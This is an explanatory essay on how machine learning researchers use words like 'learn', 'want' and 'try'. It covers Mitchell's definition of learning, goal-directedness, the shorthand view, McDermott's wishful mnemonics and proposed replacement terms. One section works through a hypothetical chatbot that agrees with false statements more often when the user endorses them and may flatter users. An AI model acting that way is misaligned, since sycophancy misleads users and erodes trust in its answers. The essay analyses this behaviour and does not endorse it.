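# How machine learning researchers talk about models learning, wanting and trying

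## What the words mean in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. People who build, train or study these programs professionally often describe them in words from human psychology. They say that a model "learns" to translate, "knows" that Paris is in France, "tries" to win a game or "wants" a reward. Philosophers use the term "intentional vocabulary" for words that attribute aims, beliefs or choices, such as *want*, *try*, *know*, *decide* and *deceive*. Anthropomorphism is a wider term for describing anything that is not human in terms of human characteristics, whether or not the speaker means it literally.

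Machine learning researchers describe models as learning, wanting and trying both in research papers, where others have counted the words, and in conversation while they work. People disagree about whether this does any harm and whether any of the descriptions are true. Some of the words have exact technical meanings and others have none, and the difference is easiest to see from the underlying arithmetic.

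### Models, parameters and training

A model is a mathematical function that takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine which output it produces for each input. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, typically has billions of parameters. The smallest possible model has one. Suppose such a model multiplies any input by its parameter, w, and w starts at 0. If the data consist of a single example, with input 1 and correct output 2, the model's output is 0, which is wrong.

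Improving it takes a measure of how wrong it is. A training objective is the quantity that a training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise or lower, and practitioners call it a loss when the procedure lowers it. A common loss is the square of the error, which in this case is

L(w) = (w − 2)²

At w = 0 the loss is 4. The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss changes as w grows. Here the slope is 2(w − 2), which at w = 0 comes to −4. A negative slope means that a larger w gives a smaller loss. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, moves the parameter against the slope by a small fraction of it. With a step size of 0.1,

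new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4

and the loss falls from 4 to (0.4 − 2)² = 2.56. A second step starts from a slope of −3.2, takes w to 0.72 and brings the loss down to about 1.64. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2, so after twenty steps w stands at about 1.98. Practitioners call a long run of such steps "learning", and would say that this model has learned to double its input.

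In a large model, the gradient is a list with one slope for every parameter, and the loss sums errors over many examples. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, so the procedure nudges billions of parameters in the direction that makes the actual next word more probable.

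The finished model in the toy case consists of the number 1.98 and an instruction to multiply. The loss, (w − 2)², is part of the training procedure and appears nowhere in the model. This distinction matters for claims about models' goals. A very large model might come to contain something that represents an objective, but nobody can establish that by pointing to the loss used to train it.

### "Learn" has a definition

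The usual definition of learning comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who wrote in 1997 that a program learns from experience E if its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with E. The textbook chapter *Machine Learning Basics* opens its account of learning algorithms with this definition. In the toy case, the task is to give the right output, the measure is the squared error and the experience is the one example. The error fell from 4 to 2.56 after a single step, so by Mitchell's definition the program had learned something.

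Practitioners usually care about performance on data not used in training, and *Machine Learning Basics* describes keeping a separate test set to measure it. The toy model also improves on an input that was not used in its training. For an input of 3, the correct output is 6, and the squared error falls from 36 at w = 0 to 23.04 at w = 0.4.

Mitchell's definition is about as close to an agreed meaning as the field gets. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Machine learning* gives it in nearly the same words, and the Imperial College course page *Definitions of Machine Learning* presents it as Mitchell's formal definition. The university slides *Intro to Machine Learning* list it alongside two others. Herbert Simon's, from 1983, says that learning enables a system to do the same task more effectively the next time, and Marvin Minsky's, from 1985, says that learning is "making useful changes in our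 minds". Simon's is close to Mitchell's, but Minsky's refers to minds, so someone who doubts that programs have minds could not apply it to them. People who disagree about machine minds can still use Mitchell's definition, because they can check whether a program's error went down.

A word keeps its older associations even after researchers give it a technical definition. The essay *learning machine learning* complains that talk about AI conflates a human faculty with an implementation technique, and in the process has reduced "learning" to taking in more and more existing knowledge. The essay draws on the education researcher Anna Sfard, who calls this picture of learning the acquisition metaphor, in which the mind is a vessel and knowledge is a fluid poured into it. Nerlich (2024), in a survey of metaphors for AI on a University of Nottingham blog, counts "learning" among the dead metaphors,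 which are so established in the field that people no longer notice them. She thinks some are riskier than others, and suggests that "neural network" may be the least dangerous because it lacks the rich everyday meaning of "reasoning".

### Agent, policy and reward

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a score. Several of its technical terms sound more psychological than they are.

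The agent is whatever selects the actions, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The policy is the rule that links states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. It may be a simple table, or a large model whose parameters a training procedure adjusts much as in the example above. The word "agent" in this sense does not imply a mind. Control engineers call the agent a controller, the environment a plant and the action a control signal, and the mathematics is the same with either set of terms.

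Designers of a program that moves through a maze often set the reward at −1 for every time step before it gets out. A run of 12 steps then totals −12 and a run of 30 steps totals −30, so a procedure that adjusts the policy to raise the expected total will favour short routes to the exit. Researchers commonly say that the agent's goal is to maximise its reward. Within the formalism this is true by definition, because the reward defines the task. Many in the field also accept a stronger claim, the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward.

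Modern reinforcement learning grew, from about 1979, out of the idea of a learning system that wants something, meaning that it adapts its behaviour to maximise a special signal from its environment. This sense of "want" is clear enough, but it describes a system while it learns. Reward scores behaviour during training. Once training is over, the policy can run in a maze for which nobody computes a reward. Whether it then aims at reward, the exit, something else or nothing is a separate question.

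### "Try" and "want" have none

These words have no equivalent of Mitchell's definition. The nearest technical term is goal-directedness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) described as the persistent pursuit of a goal. The review reported that the concept "has not been well-defined so far". Researchers have since proposed formal definitions but have not settled on one.

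The meaning of "want" is unclear even in ordinary use. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a mouse in a grid that may or may not want some cheese. They ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow counts as wanting cheese, whether a mouse wants cheese if it wants it with olives but not on its own, and whether a creature can want cheese without being aware of it. They also point out that a mouse that goes for the cheese may be after that particular piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and that one run through the grid does not show which.

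A program that leaves the maze quickly might be heading for this exit, any exit, a square of a certain colour or the end of the episode. A researcher can test whether the program has learned by stating the task and the measure in advance and then checking the score, but there is no agreed score for testing what it wants.

### One sentence and its readings

A researcher watching a dot move through a maze on her screen might say to a colleague, "The agent is trying to reach the exit." She could mean at least three things.

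She may mean only that the designers set a reward of −1 per step, that training adjusted the policy to raise the total, and that the dot now usually gets out by a short route. If so, "trying" is shorthand, and she could replace her remark with this longer technical description without losing anything she meant.

She may also be using the word to predict what the program will do. If she treats the program as trying to get out, she can predict that it will take another corridor when one is blocked. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the name "intentional stance" to predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), the stance roughly comes with the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only a question of how well people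 can model it as one.

Third, she may be claiming that the system has a certain property. Something about the program makes it select moves because they lead to the exit, whether or not anybody finds that description useful for prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats goals this way. On its account, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, though it typically becomes so through later training on instructions and human feedback. The paper adds that goal-directedness requires a persistent state that tracks what the system values, so calling a system goal-directed is a claim about what is inside it.

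In most everyday cases the readings agree, so nobody asks the researcher which one she meant. They can differ when circumstances change. Suppose the exit was in the top right corner of every training maze. A policy that heads for exits and a policy that heads for top right corners would then have behaved identically and earned identical rewards. Now somebody moves the exit to the bottom left, and the dot goes past it to the top right corner. The researcher's remark is still accurate as an abbreviation, since the designers did reward quick exits and the dot did reach them in the mazes she had seen. As a prediction, it worked until the exit moved. As a claim about a property, it was false all along, even on the runs where the dot got out.

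*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) points out that people may describe a system as having goals even when goals do not determine what it does. From here on, goal-directedness means the degree to which a system behaves as it does because it selects actions that bring about some outcome, including when circumstances change. The definition includes changed circumstances because of cases like the moved exit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formula for measuring it.

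Goal-directedness is also distinct from consciousness, which means having experiences that feel some way to the one who has them. Someone daydreaming on a train has experiences but may not be pursuing anything, and a chess program might select moves that lead to a win without feeling anything. Ordinary speech blurs the two because people who want things are generally also aware of wanting them, which is why Rajcic and Søgaard's question about the unaware mouse is unsettling. Feeling is not part of the definition, so a researcher can study what a program's behaviour depends on without settling whether the program has experiences.

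Critics of the vocabulary say that speakers switch between readings without noticing, a complaint that does not depend on which reading is correct. A researcher might first use "trying" as an abbreviation, then later reason that because the agent is trying to reach the exit, it will find the exit in a new maze. That conclusion needs one of the stronger readings, for which she has gathered no evidence. Logicians call this switch equivocation. Practitioners have noticed the risk too, and *Metaphor thinking in deep learning* (2023), by a deep learning researcher, describes leaping into a metaphor and exploring a subject from inside it. It calls the method very powerful but warns that conclusions reached this way "aren't always valid in the real world".

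People hold four views about which of these readings is right, or safe to use. The first is that practitioners use the words as shorthand and know it. The second is that people slip so easily from the shorthand into the literal meaning that the words mislead those who use them, whatever they intended. The third, which goes back to Dennett, is that saying a system is "trying" needs no justification beyond predicting its behavior well. The fourth is that the word names a property researchers can test for. One person can hold more than one of these views, for instance that the word is mostly shorthand in everyday research and that some systems do have the property.

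## The view that the words are shorthand

"The agent is trying to reach the exit" takes eight words, while the technical description of the maze program's reward, training and behaviour takes about thirty. A researcher may need to describe this behaviour many times a day. On the view that such words are shorthand, researchers say "trying" only because it is shorter, and a researcher who uses the word is not claiming that the program has a goal.

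The case for this view rests on three claims about practitioners. They share a technical paraphrase, so a colleague who hears "trying" thinks of the reward and the policy. They withdraw the word when someone challenges it. They also do not draw the conclusions that would follow if the word were literally true. For example, they do not expect a program that is "trying hard" to get tired. If all three claims hold, a practitioner's remark that a model "wants" something is not evidence that she believes it has wants, let alone that it has them.

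Engineers and scientists in other fields talk the same way. Researchers have studied machine learning laboratories too, but magnets, particle detectors and atoms are clearer examples because there is no serious dispute about whether a magnet has aims.

### A paraphrase that insiders share

Ochs, Gonzales and Jacoby (1996), in *When I come down I'm in the domain state*, examined how physicists use talk, gesture and graphs to interpret their own and their colleagues' research. In a domain state, different regions of a magnetic material are magnetized in different directions. A physicist who says "I'm in the domain state" speaks as if she were the material. Ochs and colleagues argue that physicists' grammar, gestures and graphs together create a subject that is both animate and inanimate. They think this ambiguity is important in helping physicists understand one another and reach a working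 consensus.

Two of the three had already published work on a university physics group, and the chapter probably draws on the same recordings. *The Constitution of Expert-Novice in Scientific Discourse* (Jacoby and Gonzales, 1991) used 26 videos, about 60 hours in all, of a seven-member team over six months, mostly in weekly meetings. Jacoby and Gonzales were studying how members establish who counts as the expert, but the transcripts also show how the idiom works. In one meeting Ron, the professor in charge, explains why a number in a graduate student's results cannot be trusted. He says it arises because "it takes you" half a second "to heat up". The "you" could be the student heating his sample or the sample itself, and nobody asks which. Ron goes straight on to explain that the delay produces an apparent energy barrier, which has no physical meaning because it comes from the way the student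 runs the experiment. Another student nods and then rewords her own suggestion for correcting the data.

This is good evidence for a shared paraphrase, since the same speaker gives both the loose phrase and the exact description within a few seconds. The chapter's main finding fits the shorthand view less well. If speaking as the magnet helps physicists to agree, they would lose something by using a purely technical description. A defender can answer that they would lose convenience but no content, much as they would by replacing a graph with a table of the same numbers.

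Particle physicists have a richer vocabulary for their machines. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina spent about five years observing work at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where detectors record the particles that come out of collisions. In *Primitive Classification and Postmodernity* (1994), she reports that physicists described detectors as alive, dead, blind, confused or congested. They also said that a detector could fall sick and need first aid or even "antibiotics", and that it aged, which radiation damage could speed up. She gives a fuller account in her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), in a chapter on detectors as "behavioral and social beings".

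She also reports that physicists have a technical language for the detector, and presumably for all its thousands of parts, and that they share enough of it to understand one another. An insider who hears that a detector is ageing can therefore ask how much radiation it has absorbed and how that has affected its signals.

Programmers have described this habit in themselves. The Jargon File, a glossary of slang used by hackers (in the older sense of enthusiastic programmers, not intruders), has an entry called *Anthropomorphization*. The entry gives observations from inside the culture, without recordings or counts. The glossary reached version 4.4.7 in December 2003, so the habit is much older than chatbots. In one of the entry's examples, two cards in a computer "fight over interrupt 9", meaning that both use the same line to signal the processor, so their signals interfere. According to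 the entry, hackers are among the people who know best how the programs work, and they do not talk this way out of naivety or believe that their programs are alive.

### Taking the words back

Chemistry teachers often say that atoms "want" a full outer shell. Electrons in an atom occupy layers called shells, and atoms whose outer shell is full, such as neon, rarely react. Sodium has one electron in its outer shell and chlorine is one short of a full one, so teachers say that sodium "wants" to lose an electron and chlorine "wants" to gain one.

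Taber and Watts (1996), in *The secret life of the chemical bond*, report an interview in which a student was asked whether he meant this kind of language literally. Keith Taber held long interviews with his own students, who were over 16 and studying advanced-level chemistry at an English further education college. One student said that certain electrons in a bond "belong to" chlorine. When Taber asked whether the atom actually owned them, the student immediately dropped the language of ownership and said that the electrons had originated from chlorine and the two atoms now shared them.

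Another student used "belong" about the same kind of bond and had no such replacement. When Taber asked how she would tell a chlorine electron from a carbon electron outside the molecule, she said she didn't think anyone could. A third, whom the paper calls Jas, agreed that a sodium atom wants to form compounds, enjoys it and "gets its kicks" from it. Taber then asked about single-celled animals that swim away from acid. Jas said they do so without thinking. Atoms don't think either, she said, and bonding "just happens". Minutes later she again said the atom really did want to form a compound, and that it was probably jealous of other sodium atoms that had found chlorine. When Taber pressed her once more, she decided it had no feelings at all.

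Taber and Watts distinguish weak anthropomorphism, which is metaphor, from a strong kind that explains a reaction by what the atoms desire. They worry about the strong kind because a student who is satisfied that sodium "wants" to react has no reason to look for an explanation in energy and electrical forces. The full-shell rule also does little to explain hydrogen bonds and other attractions students meet later. Taber and Watts offer the interviews as illustrations rather than results, so they cannot be used to judge how common either kind is.

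The obvious defence is that these were learners, who picked up the idiom before they understood the physics. An exchange from Jay Lemke's work on classroom talk suggests that people who have both can recognise the idiom as shorthand. A teacher said that electrons come in pairs because "they like to have these opposite spins", and a student called out, "They like to?" Lemke took this as teasing, since the students knew that "like to" was a slightly humorous way of saying "tend to". *The role of anthropomorphisms in students' reasoning about chemical structure and bonding* (Manneh, Hamza and colleagues, 2018) presents a case in which students' anthropomorphic talk is continuous with their technical talk, and others in which it helps them to distinguish or connect concepts. It also cites research that finds such talk at all levels of education and even among scientific experts.

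Jas's case is still a problem for the argument. She withdrew the idiom when challenged but was using it in earnest a few minutes later, so withdrawing an idiom in conversation does not show that the speaker will reason without its literal meaning afterwards. Evidence of that has to come from what people go on to infer and do.

### Inferences that nobody draws

English law once held that husband and wife were one person. Knorr Cetina gives this as an example of a legal fiction and describes some such fictions as condensed versions of legal rules. Lawyers knew that the one-person doctrine was a fiction and used it for particular purposes, and no one took it literally.

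Physicists seem to treat their detectors similarly. A physicist who says that a detector is ageing will monitor it for radiation damage, as she would if she had described the problem in technical terms. She would be taking the word literally if pity made her hesitate to switch the machine off, and nothing in Knorr Cetina's account suggests that anyone hesitated for that reason. The physicists also don't use this language to win support. When laboratories justify a new detector to governments, they talk about new particles, industrial spin-offs and international competition, not sickness and blindness. Knorr Cetina found the reverse in molecular biology, where researchers treated mice and microbes as machines. If such language simply reported what researchers believed to be alive, we would have to conclude that the biologists doubted mice were alive.

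Knorr Cetina argues that the detector talk is more than a manner of speaking, and says that such fictions are "not idle rhetoric". She contrasts them with legal fictions, which their users recognise as fictions, and argues that the detector vocabulary reflects how people in the laboratory classify and treat the things around them. For the physicists, she writes, the detector is a physiological being with needs, and they must treat it like one. Her argument undermines the idea that the words are decoration more than the idea that they are shorthand, because the detector's "needs" are for repair and correction, which physicists can specify in technical terms.

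The Jargon File's main explanation has little to do with abbreviation, though its denial that hackers are naive makes it easy to read as support for the shorthand view. It claims that hackers take a mechanistic view of people. If a human being is a biological machine that can have intentions, then "the program wants to go into an infinite loop" is no more absurd than a person saying that he wants some chocolate. Someone who thinks this has no reason to take back the word "wants", because he means the same thing by it when he talks about people. The entry also accepts two other explanations. One is that the talk expresses humility about complex systems. The other is that when a programmer says the code "got confused", he was the one confused about what he wanted the computer to do, and the code reproduced his confusion. This last explanation does supply a paraphrase, but it is about the programmer.

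The same words can therefore be shorthand from one programmer and a sincere claim from another, depending on how each uses them. Academic computer scientists, most famously Edsger Dijkstra, have objected to this way of talking in general.

### Three tests

A listener can apply three tests to a particular remark.

A speaker passes the paraphrase test if she can replace the phrase with a technical description and accept that description as all she meant. Of the two students who used the word "belong", the one who said that the electrons had originated from chlorine passes, and the one who could not say what the word meant fails.

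The cancellation test checks whether a speaker can deny the literal meaning of her words without contradicting herself. The philosopher Paul Grice used a test of this kind to separate what a sentence means from what it suggests. "The cards fight over interrupt 9, though of course neither is angry" makes sense, but "It's a triangle, though it doesn't have three sides" contradicts itself.

The action test is whether the speaker predicts, plans or builds anything that only the literal reading would justify. It is the most demanding test, because a person can give a good paraphrase when asked and then forget it on returning to work. Jas did something close to this within a single interview.

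### "The model learnt the labels"

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog", and afterwards labels 990 of them correctly. A researcher who says that it learnt the labels could instead say that its accuracy on the training photographs is 99%. If she also meant that it can label new photographs, she can say so and measure that too. The two scores can differ. If somebody had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, a large model might still get 990 of the training photographs right but only about 500 out of 1,000 new ones, no better than guessing. The phrase "learnt the labels" is ambiguous, but each of its meanings can be scored, much as in Tom Mitchell's definition of learning.

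The sentence passes the other tests easily. "It learnt the labels, but it has no idea what a cat is" contains no contradiction. A researcher who believes the sentence will check the accuracy on new photographs before she relies on the model, as she would if she believed the paraphrase.

"Learn" is easier to treat as shorthand because it has been in technical use for so long. Taber and Watts make a similar point about chemistry, where constant use has turned the metaphor of atoms "sharing" electrons into a literal term. Orr, the deep learning researcher who warned about reasoning from inside a metaphor, thinks that most words in computer science and machine learning started out as metaphors, such as "layer", "policy" and "adversary".

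### "The model wants to please the user"

Suppose researchers put 100 false statements to a chatbot. When the user gives no opinion, it agrees with 10 of them. When the user says he believes the statement, it agrees with 40. Somebody looking at the results says the model wants to please the user.

One possible paraphrase is that people who rated the model's answers gave higher scores to answers that agreed with them, and that training made such answers more probable. Another is that the model agrees with false statements 30 percentage points more often when the user has endorsed them. Both are clear, and the researchers could check them. But neither mentions pleasing anyone, and the speaker might not accept either as all that she meant.

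To help find out, the researchers could tell the chatbot that this user enjoys being corrected, then repeat the test. If it still agrees with 40 of the statements, it is echoing opinions whether or not that pleases the user. If it now agrees with only 5, "wants to please" predicted a change that "agrees 30 points more often" did not. The drop would not prove that the model has an aim, since training it to follow instructions might produce the same result. But a speaker who expected the drop before the test meant more by "wants to please" than the 30-point difference.

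The sentence is also harder to cancel. "It wants to please the user, but it feels nothing" is fine, because goal-directedness doesn't involve feeling. "It wants to please the user, but it doesn't choose its answers for their effect on him" is much odder. A speaker who meant only the 30 points can say it without contradicting herself, but a speaker who meant to explain why the model agrees has withdrawn her explanation.

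The action test depends on what the speaker's team does next. If they stop treating the model's agreement as support for their ideas, they are acting on the measured difference. If they also expect it to praise bad work, hold back unwelcome news and change its approach for a user who dislikes flattery, they are relying on the claim that it aims to please. Those expectations may be right, but the team is no longer using the phrase as shorthand.

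### When nobody knows the mechanism

The comparisons with other fields are weaker for large trained networks, because nobody may be able to describe the mechanism behind the words. Engineers designed the detector and can describe its parts, and chemists can replace what sodium "wants" with energies and electrical forces. Anyone with access to a chatbot's model can print out a description that is in one sense complete, made up of billions of parameters and the instructions for multiplying them. But no one can tell from that printout why the chatbot agreed with a false statement, and people who say "it wants to please the user" don't have the printout in mind. If shorthand has to stand for a mechanism that the speaker understands, such phrases are not shorthand here. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that mental words were most useful for exactly such poorly understood systems,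 but that is a reason to use them whether or not they are shorthand.

Defenders of the shorthand view can reply that a paraphrase of the behaviour is enough. A doctor in 1950 who said that aspirin "fights" a fever did not know how it worked, which was explained only in the 1970s. But she could still have said all she meant, which was that feverish patients who took it usually had a lower temperature a few hours later. Scientific explanations generally stop well short of the lowest level. Taber and Watts point out that Crick and Watson took much of the chemistry and X-ray physics for granted when they worked out the structure of DNA, and were still doing science. By the same standard, "it agrees 30 points more often when the user has stated a belief" is a good technical description, even though it leaves out what happens inside the network.

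This reply seems right, and it justifies much everyday talk. But a behavioural paraphrase covers only the conditions that someone has tested or is willing to specify. The chemist can use her account of sodium to predict what will happen when the temperature or the neighbouring atoms change, because it describes what produces the behaviour. The speaker can't use the 30 points to predict how the model will respond to a user who likes being corrected. She can add a clause for him, another for users who want subtler flattery, and another for users who change their minds mid-conversation. If she is prepared to assert that the model will do whatever pleases the user in each new case, she is attributing goal-directedness to it, even if every clause in her paraphrase is about behaviour.

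## The view that the words mislead the people who use them

A researcher may measure a difference of 30 percentage points, say that a chatbot wants to please its users, and then expect it to flatter people in ways nobody has tested. Critics of intentional vocabulary think that researchers often do this and rarely notice. They claim that naming something after a human ability before studying it makes it harder to find out what it does. To argue this, they don't have to show that models lack aims or knowledge.

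Critics make three complaints about such words, often without distinguishing them: the words hide how a program works, assume a conclusion nobody has argued for, and help to sell the program. A speaker's use of the words can be open to just one of these complaints. The text that critics cite most is a short, funny paper from 1976.

### McDermott's renaming test

In the 1970s, programmers wrote and named the procedures and data structures in AI programs by hand. The names do not affect how a program runs, so programmers choose mnemonics, names that remind them what each part is for. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that his fellow AI researchers named parts after what they hoped the parts would do. He called such names wishful mnemonics.

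McDermott's main example is a researcher who names the main loop of a program, the instructions it repeats for as long as it runs, UNDERSTAND. The researcher is supposed to show that the program understands something, but by choosing this name he assumes that it does. McDermott wrote that he "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead, and then try to persuade people, starting with himself, that G0034 carries out part of the process of understanding. The new name looks like a gensym, a meaningless symbol that the programming language Lisp generates on request.

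Suppose the loop compares each sentence with 40 stored patterns, such as "X gave Y to Z", and fills in the blanks. The program can answer that Bob has the book when given "Ann gave the book to Bob", but it finds no match for "Bob got the book from Ann". A programmer who thinks of the loop as UNDERSTAND will tend to see this failure as a small gap in the program's grasp of English. If she thinks of the loop as G0034, she will see a procedure that handles 40 patterns and expect it to fail on most other sentences too.

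The test also works on data. Some programs of the time stored knowledge as a semantic network, a set of labelled nodes joined by labelled links. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* retells McDermott's example, in which an IS-A link joins the node HAPPINESS to the node STATE-OF-MIND. The program seems to contain a fact about happiness. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program contains only the statement that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious".

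McDermott did not insist on meaningless names. The General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s, had caused a lot of needless excitement, and he suggested that its creators should have called it what it was, a Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher. He also admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed, as Ireson-Paine notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a summary of McDermott's paper.

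Brooker, Dutton and Mair (2019), in *The new ghosts in the machine*, wrote a short program that can be put to the same test. It draws random whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, adds each new one to a list called "learned_numbers", skips any repeats, and stops when the list holds 1,000 numbers. On one run it skipped 5,893 draws. Brooker and colleagues observe that people can say the program has learned to avoid numbers it knows, or that it stores results and checks them with a conditional statement, and that which description fits depends on the context.

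Tom Mitchell's definition of learning gives a firmer answer. If the task is to draw a new number, the program gets worse with experience: its first draw is certain to be new, but once the list holds 999 numbers, the chance of drawing a new one is 2 in 1,001. If the task is to spot repeats, the program is perfect from the start, so it never improves. The name "learned_numbers" is therefore wrong even in the technical sense, and changing it to G0034 makes the error easier to notice.

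The test applies to less of a modern language model, because nobody names its billions of parameters individually. In that respect, they are already like symbols called G0034. Researchers instead attach wishful names to techniques, tests of ability and the behaviour of the whole system.

### Hiding the mechanism

Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist, objected to this way of talking on technical grounds. In *On anthropomorphism in science*, a talk he gave in 1985, he described entering a lecture hall at a conference, hearing the words "When this guy wants to talk to that guy", and leaving. The guys were two components of a computer network. Dijkstra argued that a speaker who pictures components as people puts himself in their place and follows events through time, with one component sending and then another replying. He thought this was a well-known way to produce faulty designs,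 because the number of cases to consider explodes.

Two components that take ten steps each can interleave their steps in 184,756 different orders, too many for anyone to imagine. A designer can instead look for a condition that is true at the start, such as that the components have received no more messages than they have sent, and show that each of the twenty steps preserves it, which means it holds in every order.

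Everyone in that hall presumably knew that network components have no wishes, and the speaker could easily have taken back "wants". That would not have answered Dijkstra, who objected to how the speaker reasoned. But people can use such words without reasoning that way. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses said that a component "knows" a fact if the fact holds in every state of the whole network that is consistent with the component's own state. They used this definition to prove theorems about what components can achieve when messages may get lost, and their proofs cover all the possible orders of events at once, as Dijkstra wanted.

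Murray Shanahan makes a related complaint about language models in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon, and it answers "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that the person has really asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the text the model was trained on. Knowing which words usually follow a question is different from knowing something about the Moon. He also holds that something has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world. A bare model, which only continues text, has no way to do that. He treats a system that connects the model to a search engine or a camera as a separate case.

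Shanahan accepts ordinary uses of the words, such as saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. He finds this harmless because nobody goes on to tell the watch to get its act together. He worries more about language models because they are so fluent that people may start treating them as if the words were literally true. He advises people to keep reminding themselves how the systems work.

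It is less clear what people should remember. "It predicts the next word" describes the training objective, not what the finished model contains. A network might give "Armstrong" a high probability because it has stored one common phrase, or because it has stored something that it also uses to answer questions in French about Apollo 11. "Next-word prediction" covers both cases, so a speaker who says it instead of "knows" still hides the mechanism. Shanahan considers an objection of this kind and replies that a bare model still can't check its words against the world, whatever is inside it. This may be right, but it is an argument about the model's connection to the world, not its mechanism.

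Brooker and colleagues argue that the surface grammar shared by terms such as "machine learning" and "neural nets" misleadingly suggests that something like human thought is going on inside the algorithm. They take the idea of surface grammar from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. "Learning" comes from a verb, so people look for someone or something doing the learning. Their example is the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. On their account, the team held that AlphaGo does not know it is playing, but still wrote of its "mastering" the game.

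They examine very little practice, and describe their three cases more as materials to think with than as empirical studies. One case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, and another is their own code, including the program that collects numbers. Only the third comes from a workplace, and it consists of a few messages between two data scientists who were improving an algorithm that picks relevant news articles for business users. They had removed bad examples from its training data, which left 2,087 of 3,774 positive examples and 977 of 4,743 negative ones. On the cleaned data the algorithm correctly rejected 91% of the irrelevant examples, against 54% on the old data. The data scientist who reported this gain warned that it might only reflect training examples that were too alike.

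These messages include "training set" and "your trained eye", the latter about a colleague. Brooker and colleagues find no sign that either writer confused the two kinds of training. They conclude that the words are harmless in their working context and mainly confuse analytic philosophers who treat them as claims about minds. The sample is tiny, but it supports the shorthand view better than the view that practitioners mislead themselves.

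### Replacement names

Inie, Zukerman and Bender (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, examined scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts, and proposed replacements for the anthropomorphic phrases they contained. Mirjam Glessmer, in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, lists their eight categories of these phrases. Some phrases present a system as a thinker ("learning", "believing") or credit it with products of thought ("skills"). Others give it emotions ("struggling"), acts of communication ("answering"), agency ("helping") or a human role ("tutor"). The last two categories are names and pronouns, as in "who's right?", and biological metaphors such as "seeing".

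They rewrite "the model consumes data" as "data is used in setting model weights" (the model's parameters). The new sentence is more informative because it replaces a metaphor of eating, which explained nothing, with a description of what happens to the model. They also replace "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT" because, they argue, the first version obscures whose goals are involved. But if the students' marks went up, the new version leaves out that ChatGPT helped them, since students can use a program without benefiting from it.

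*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026), an essay for a general audience, recommends saying what a model is "good for" rather than "good at", because "good at" suggests that it has skills. This is sensible advice for someone choosing a product. It would be awkward for a researcher testing whether a model can do something that nobody should use it for, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails. The researcher needs to say that the model performs the task well without implying that it serves a purpose.

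*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) replaces "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", which it explains as covering systems that automate particular tasks and rely on statistical analysis of large datasets. "Automation" also has a mental origin, in a Greek word for acting of one's own will. Hardly anyone notices this meaning now, so the word is a dead metaphor, as Nerlich says "learning" is.

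Other replacements are more obviously metaphorical. *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* objects to saying that a program "recognizes" a face and prefers to say that it is "crunching numbers", but concedes that this is "another metaphor". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, discusses a proposal by Voinea and colleagues to replace "digital twin", a name for a system that imitates a particular person, with "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind", which contains the word "mind". The overview uses this example to show how hard it is to find terms without unsupported assumptions, and recommends describing a system by its demonstrated capacities.

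LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) give the longest list of replacements, in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. They offer it as an aid for researchers talking to journalists and policymakers, and accept that the usual terms may be useful or unavoidable among specialists. They replace "learning" with "parameter updates or inference-time adaptation", which is exact enough, and "knowledge" with "statistical association or memorised text", although "memorised" is also a word for something people do. They replace "hallucination", the usual name for a model's false or invented output, with "output divergence from training distribution". But they say elsewhere that a model that invents a citation is producing a likely sequence given its training distribution, and it is hard to see how both could be literal descriptions of the same event.

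Replacing psychological words with mechanical ones can still be useful, because a metaphor about machinery is less likely than one about minds to make a reader expect sympathy or ambition from a model. But a technical-sounding phrase can be just as inaccurate, and people may check it less carefully because it sounds more cautious.

### Assuming the conclusion

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt describe a habit they call suggestive definition. An author coins a technical term from everyday language, and the term keeps its everyday associations without any argument that they apply. Their examples include techniques named "curiosity" and "fear", and tasks named "reading comprehension".

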